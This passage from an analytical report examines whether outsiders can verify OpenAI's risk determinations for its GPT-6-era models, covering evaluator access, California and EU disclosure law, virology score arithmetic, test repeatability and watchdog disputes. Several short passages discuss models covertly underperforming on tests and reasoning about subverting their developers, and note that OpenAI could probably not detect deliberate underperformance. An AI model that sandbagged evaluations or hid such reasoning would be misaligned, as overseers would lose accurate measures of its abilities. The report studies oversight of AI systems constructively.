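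Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

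OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. The pilots may be a first step, as OpenAI says, but the limits already affect what they can find. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning from Nightingale researchers that the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

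None of the four is assigned to review a preparedness determination. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An assessor could finish its work without considering whether GPT-6.2 Sol belonged below High for self-improvement.

Apollo's work could still affect such determinations indirectly. It will examine the claim, among others, that people could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers. Astra's rating below Critical in biology depends on the model not having covertly underperformed, so readers would have a reason to trust the low scores less if Apollo found such reasoning hard to detect. The opposite finding would strengthen OpenAI's case, at least for the models that Apollo studied.

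### What the law requires

California law and European rules require OpenAI to disclose things that its own framework makes optional. Neither requires it to publish the internal reports.

The California act requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

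Companies may sign Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, the main document goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

| | California's act | The EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The safety framework; a transparency report with summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
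| Authorities only | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models; reports of critical safety incidents | The full framework and model report; reports of serious incidents |
| Grounds for leaving things out of the public version | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Keeping safeguards effective; protecting sensitive commercial information |
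| Duty to explain a redaction | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | None for individual cuts |

The California rule on redactions is the most useful for readers. A developer that redacts a document must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. OpenAI's disclosure clause has no such requirement. If the rule applied to everything missing from the Astra card, the single sentence about information unsuitable for the public would seem inadequate.

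The duty to explain redactions probably doesn't apply so widely, because the act requires only summaries. A company that leaves the awkward parts out of a short summary arguably hasn't redacted anything. The duty applies most clearly when a company removes text from a document it has to publish, such as its safety framework.

It is also unclear which OpenAI document the rule covers. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it records its assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", and it uses that name for California's transparency report. But the law requires California's report to be public, whereas the European one goes in full to the AI Office. OpenAI does not say which document meets the California requirement, though it could do so in one line of each system card.

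The European report may contain much of what is missing from the Astra card. Under its governance framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. The code requires the model report to include this reasoning. The public summary of Astra's safeguards doesn't assess the remaining risk, so the AI Office may be the only body outside OpenAI that routinely receives such an assessment.

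A regulator should also receive an assessment against nearly the same levels as High and Critical. The top cyber tier in the governance framework repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, and the upper biological tiers closely match High and Critical. The exception is self-improvement, which OpenAI puts under loss of control, where the middle tier combines expert-level performance on long tasks with an ability to evade detection. A regulator that wanted to check the split between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol might therefore receive a report on a somewhat different question.

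Under the code, developers should also involve independent evaluators for most models that carry systemic risk, and give them "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. In its governance framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input, including independent opinions to help the Safety Advisory Group assess a proposed deployment.

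### A check, or another party to trust?

An outside body acts as a check on OpenAI when it can choose what to examine, see the evidence and publicly disagree. The UK institute comes closest to meeting these conditions, in its work on cybersecurity. Its Zero Energy result could have embarrassed OpenAI by showing that Astra failed against a well-designed network, and readers can give the result weight because the institute built the network. SecureBio and Irregular provide a weaker check, since OpenAI pays its testers unless they decline payment, and it probably has to approve what they publish.

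All three check what the model can do, but not how OpenAI combined the evidence into a determination or whether the safeguards were good enough for release. The board's committee and the AI Office are best placed to examine those judgements, and neither has to publish its view. It is mildly reassuring for the public to learn that these two bodies have seen the full argument, but it mostly means trusting them as well as OpenAI.

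This access probably protects readers better against dishonesty than against poor judgement. Inventing a test score would be a serious risk for OpenAI because outside testers have their own results, employees could report the fabrication, and a false statement about catastrophic risk could break California law. But OpenAI could still honestly set a threshold in the wrong place or give too much weight to a test that measures the wrong thing.

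OpenAI could address this without publishing anything dangerous. Before each major release, it could give the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report to an outside reviewer and let that reviewer publish a short statement of whether it agrees with the determinations and why. The gpt-oss review shows that the company can share its methods with outsiders and publish its disagreements with them. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research doubts that embedded evaluation will be worth much if findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". OpenAI's leadership would find it hard to ignore a reviewer's disagreement that appeared in the system card on the day of release.

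## How far can an outside reader check a determination?

A reader without access to OpenAI can ask four questions about a determination:

- Do the numbers in the system card support OpenAI's own statements?
- Could someone else repeat the test?
- Does an independent measurement agree?
- Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?

A determination can do well on some of these and badly on others. Even if OpenAI reported a score correctly and an outside tester confirmed it, OpenAI could still be wrong about what the score means for a novice with a laboratory.

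### Checking the card against itself

Most of the figures in the GPT-6 Astra card are consistent with each other. On Sandbox Bench, for example, the successes OpenAI lists for each kind of target add up to the stated total. The figures the card quotes from outside testers also match what those testers published, including Irregular's FrontierCyber totals and SecureBio's score for Astra on the DNA-screening test.

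The summary at the front of the card may overstate how much of Astra's use is monitored. In it, OpenAI writes that it has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. But the monitor does not run on the Chat Completions API, the developer interface where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. The summary is therefore accurate only if developers can't use tools there even with reasoning switched off. The difference is probably small in practice, but OpenAI could remove the doubt with one more sentence.

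Arithmetic can also narrow down how many runs OpenAI averaged to get its virology score of 55.78%. No average over two, three or four runs gives that score, but five runs would, with 898 correct answers out of 1,610. Five runs also fit the refusal-adjusted score of 63.11% (1,016 out of 1,610). OpenAI therefore seems to have run the test at least five times, assuming that every run covered all the questions. The same method suggests at least three runs for ProtocolQA Open-Ended, if OpenAI marked each answer either right or wrong.

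But a card can be consistent and still be wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health test scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluations. Even a careful reader of the first version would have had little chance of noticing the error.

### The virology score, worked through

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.78% on the virology test, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio, which developed the test, measured 57.8%. To compare these figures, a reader has to treat refusals in the same way for all of them. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, and the two scores from OpenAI are enough to do the same:

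1. OpenAI's two scores differ only in how they treat refusals, so Astra refused 63.11 − 55.78 = 7.33% of the questions, or about 24 of the 322 in a typical run.
2. It answered the other 92.67%.
3. Of the questions it answered, it got 55.78 ÷ 92.67 = 60.2% right.

The comparable scores are therefore 60.2% from OpenAI and 57.8% from SecureBio, a gap of 2.4 percentage points.

The next step is to confirm that both organisations used the same questions. OpenAI describes 322 questions from SecureBio, some with images. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio says that its Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, has 322 questions and includes images. The expert average that OpenAI cites, 22.1%, also appears in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the test from when SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it. (SecureBio's latest chart puts the expert baseline at 21.6%, so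 it may have recalculated this figure.)

SecureBio also has a revised version, VCT-v2, which makes it harder for models to find shortcuts. Astra scored 57.7% on VCT-v2, so the comparison would hardly change if OpenAI had used it instead. The question sets therefore almost certainly match. The match would have been less clear for OpenAI's earlier models, because the older cards described a set of 350 questions.

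Chance probably doesn't explain the 2.4-point gap. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. If the ±0.3 is a standard error, and Astra's scores vary about as much from run to run, a five-run average and a ten-run average should usually differ by less than one point, and very rarely by as much as 2.4.

A likelier explanation is that the two organisations tested different versions of the model. SecureBio had a pre-release checkpoint, and OpenAI may have trained the model further afterwards. SecureBio also tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, built on one checkpoint but with different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. If safeguards alone can move the score by about three points, a gap of 2.4 points between two checkpoints is unsurprising.

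The two versions may also have refused different questions. Suppose SecureBio's checkpoint refused none, like its GPT-5.5 checkpoint on this test, and did equally well on the questions that OpenAI's version answered. It would then have scored 57.8% overall if it got about 28% of the remaining questions right, which is plausible if Astra tends to refuse harder questions. In that case, the two versions would have the same ability, and the whole gap would come from which questions each organisation left out. SecureBio's refusal rate for Astra on this test would settle this, but the card does not include it.

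The independent measurement is broadly consistent with OpenAI's. It can't confirm the score to within a point or two, but every version of the score is so far above the 31% threshold that this precision isn't necessary.

Outsiders can rarely do even this much. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 AI models from many developers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, the results differed by more than 5% about half the time. OpenAI and SecureBio did better than that on Astra.

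### Who could repeat the tests?

SecureBio could make its measurement because it owned the questions and OpenAI gave it a suitable version of the model. Most people have neither.

| Availability | Examples | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro | A version of Astra that does not refuse the tasks |
| Public in part | ProtocolQA Open-Ended, adapted from questions by the research organisation FutureHouse; PostTrainBench Lite | OpenAI's adaptations and grading details |
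| Held by an outside tester | The virology test; FrontierCyber | The tester's cooperation and a version that does not refuse |
| Held by OpenAI or its partners | The tacit-knowledge test; TroubleshootingBench; all four current Critical biology tests; Sandbox Bench; the research bugs | Unpublished questions, data or code |

Even the public cybersecurity tests are hard for outsiders to repeat. OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without its production safeguards, but the released model refuses most requests to write an exploit. OpenAI does not offer its helpful-only versions to the public.

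Biology is also difficult to check because OpenAI uses blocks and account bans as well as refusals. Someone who submitted hundreds of questions about troubleshooting virus experiments would look much like the persistent users those measures are meant to stop. OpenAI's access programme for eligible life-sciences organisations might help some researchers, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous requests.

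Differences in grading can also prevent outsiders from reproducing a result. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro was unreliable at detecting whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added a second AI agent to check and told the benchmark's maintainer about the improvement. Until the maintainer adopts it, anyone who uses the public grader may get a different score from OpenAI's, even when grading the same answers.

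The easiest test to repeat may be PostTrainBench Lite, one of the self-improvement tests. OpenAI names the three small models Astra had to improve and the four benchmarks it had to improve them on, and gives the scoring formula. Each of the 12 tasks uses one H100 chip for five hours, so attempting them all once would take 60 hours of chip time. Astra is also unlikely to refuse to train a small model to do arithmetic. An outsider would still have to reconstruct the instructions and the judge that looks for cheating, and read OpenAI's result off a chart.

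Among the biological tests, ProtocolQA Open-Ended is the most promising for an outside reader to repeat, because Astra refused only about 4% of its questions, which concern common published procedures. But repeating it would not confirm the results OpenAI relied on, because it is the only High test on which Astra scored below the threshold.

A researcher who repeats a test weeks after release could also get a different result because the model's behaviour has changed, even if the original result was correct. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now regularly reruns BioTIER, its set of 542 prompts for testing biological refusals. In the first month of results, most models' scores were steady, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose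 from about 37% to about 57%.

OpenAI could make its tests easier to repeat without releasing a helpful-only model to everyone. It could keep a fixed version of each major model, with the safeguards used in testing, and let vetted researchers run approved tests on it. This would not be enough for tests that rely on unpublished data held by OpenAI or its partners. OpenAI seems to be adding more of these tests, including the Bio-Probe test that Turner describes, and has a good reason to, since models can't have memorised unpublished data.

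### What other independent measurements add

SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models on the virology test with broadly consistent scoring, so its results are easier to follow over time than OpenAI's.

| Model | Score on the virology test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% |

The scores rise by two to four points from each 2026 model to the next, though the test conditions varied a little. The Sol score, from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, is for the model without Codex, the software in which OpenAI's coding agents run. Most of the scores come from pre-release versions.

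OpenAI says that some of Astra's refusal-adjusted scores jumped mostly because the model refused more often. SecureBio's other tests help to check this claim, and they support it. If OpenAI is right, scores that leave refusals out should have changed much less, and SecureBio's did. Astra scored about four points higher than Sol on the virology test, but lower on a test about especially dangerous human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and on a test of rare specialist knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%).

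A reader could also easily misjudge how much Astra improved on Sol in ReproBAIT, a test in which an agent has to rebuild biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the tools' published performance, against 69% for Sol. But SecureBio said in its earlier report that Sol reached 82%. The improvement is therefore either 14 percentage points or 1, depending on which Sol figure the reader uses.

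OpenAI describes the comparison as "across the same six tasks", which probably explains the discrepancy. SecureBio may have changed the tasks between the two assessments, or the two figures may be for different versions of Sol. The 83% and 69% are probably the right pair to compare, since they cover the same tasks. A footnote explaining the older figure would have spared readers from guessing.

In cybersecurity, the clearest outside support for a boundary that OpenAI drew comes from the UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated company network. EconoTimes reported that Astra, rated Critical, succeeded in every completed run, while Sol, rated High, succeeded in none. The test confirms that the two models perform very differently on a task that OpenAI did not design, but it doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place.

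Agreement between testers is weaker evidence when a model scores low, because OpenAI found that it probably could not reliably detect it if Astra deliberately underperformed. Independent measurements are therefore more useful for confirming that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

### Does the conclusion follow?

OpenAI's statement that Astra exceeded the virology threshold passes every check above. Concluding from this that Astra should count as High is a much larger step, which a reader can examine by applying the same threshold to an older model. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. o3 would have comfortably passed today's threshold, yet OpenAI placed it below High in April 2025.

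The comparison shows that a high virology score was not enough for a High determination in 2025. It does not show that OpenAI was wrong about either model, because OpenAI's framework treats a threshold as a sign that needs interpreting, and o3's other results may have been weaker. To understand why OpenAI rated o3 and Astra differently, a reader has to look at the other tests and at OpenAI's judgement, but can recalculate only the test scores.

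OpenAI bases its finding that Astra is below Critical in biology on the scores from its own four tests. The card also reports SecureBio's results, some of which count against this finding. Besides the gain on ReproBAIT, SecureBio found that the two versions of Astra it tested were the first models to generate designable proteins within the limits of its design task. In these tests, the model carries out long tasks with software, whereas in OpenAI's four tests it makes predictions. OpenAI does not explain how much weight, if any, it gave to SecureBio's results.

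A reader can also compare outside findings with the written definition of Critical. SecureBio's own scientists questioned a helpful-only version of Sol and concluded that it "provided meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", meaning tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio added that human input was still necessary because of the model's limited judgement. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's decision to rate Sol only High, because the Critical definition requires that the model enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and a model can speed up an expert's ordinary work without doing that. But the findings suggest that Sol may be closer to the Critical threshold than the four prediction tests imply.

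In each of these cases, a reader can find a question that the published evidence leaves open, but can't tell whether OpenAI considered it. The Safety Advisory Group may have discussed SecureBio's findings at length. OpenAI could show what it considered by publishing a paragraph for each determination that names the strongest evidence against its conclusion and explains why it wasn't persuaded. This would be the easiest improvement available, since OpenAI would not have to run another test or publish any dangerous detail.

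### What systematic reviews have found

Several groups have scored AI developers' disclosures against fixed criteria. Most of the reviews predate the 2026 cards, and they measure different things.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, covers o3 and o4-mini. It scores each item on a long list of disclosures as one point or zero, and gives an example of an answer that would have earned the point. The first 29 items are about training data and computing resources, and OpenAI earned one point on them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

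These items affect whether a reader can trust the test scores behind a decision about biological or cyber risk. OpenAI suspects that some of the ExploitBench flaws may have been in Astra's training data, and outsiders can't investigate this without knowing what that data contained. For o3, OpenAI said that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, which was too vague to earn a point. The corresponding section of the Astra card gives less detail, mentioning only "diverse datasets" and some filtering.

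*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

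This rating covers what companies promise in their frameworks. It is weak evidence of what they publish in system cards, since a company could have a vague policy and detailed cards, or the reverse. The low scores also reflect a demanding standard, which compares AI companies with aviation, an industry that had decades to develop its practices. But one of the main complaints is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and this still applies to OpenAI, which has not replaced the April 2025 framework. Another complaint, that companies revise their policies without a change log, applies less to OpenAI, which included one with version 2.

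Reuel and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, after several of that year's models but before Astra. They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as the prompt template and the maximum length of the answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. OpenAI's account of the virology test also omits the prompt and any limit on the answer's length. OpenAI's biological section is therefore not unusually poor by industry standards, and its thresholds and expert baselines probably put it ahead of many reports.

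STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, is the reporting standard closest to this subject, but nobody appears to have published a STREAM score for any of OpenAI's 2026 cards. Outside testers are also developing standards for their own work. SecureBio compared its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra with AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and included the comparison in its full report. OpenAI could compare its next card with STREAM and publish the results. Readers would then know which details it left out deliberately and which it overlooked.

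Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, argued more broadly in 2025 that developers' evaluation reports mostly fail to support their claims. Models often appear to do well on the tests, and he said the companies seldom explain why they take such results as evidence of safety. He also thought the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to judge how serious this failure was.

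OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. It now publishes a threshold for each biological test and, for SHP2, explains why a low score suggests limited ability. It also treats its main models as High in biology, so it no longer has to argue that strong scores on the troubleshooting tests are harmless. The criticism still applies to Astra's self-improvement determination, where OpenAI reported improved results without explaining in the text how far they were from High.

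### Disputing a decision from the published text

Outsiders have also used OpenAI's published documents to challenge a specific release. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model at that level, and said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

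Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI denied the allegation. OpenAI said the requirement applied only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous.

The Midas Project could raise this dispute without confidential evidence because it had OpenAI's rule, the determination and a description of the safeguards. OpenAI's reply was much harder for outsiders to assess. They could compare the two readings of the rule, but the judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy depended on proxy tests and the opinions of people inside the company. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI would have done better to clarify it before the release, when its choice of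 reading would have looked less convenient.

The law may not settle such disputes quickly either. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. Measurable requirements would make violations easier to prove, which gives companies some reason to keep the wording vague.

Published text can also lead to smaller corrections. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI revised its account of the alignment tests. It clarified which tests it had built after training and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. OpenAI does not say whether outside criticism prompted these changes. It recorded them in a public change log, so readers who had relied on the first version could at least see that the account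 had changed.
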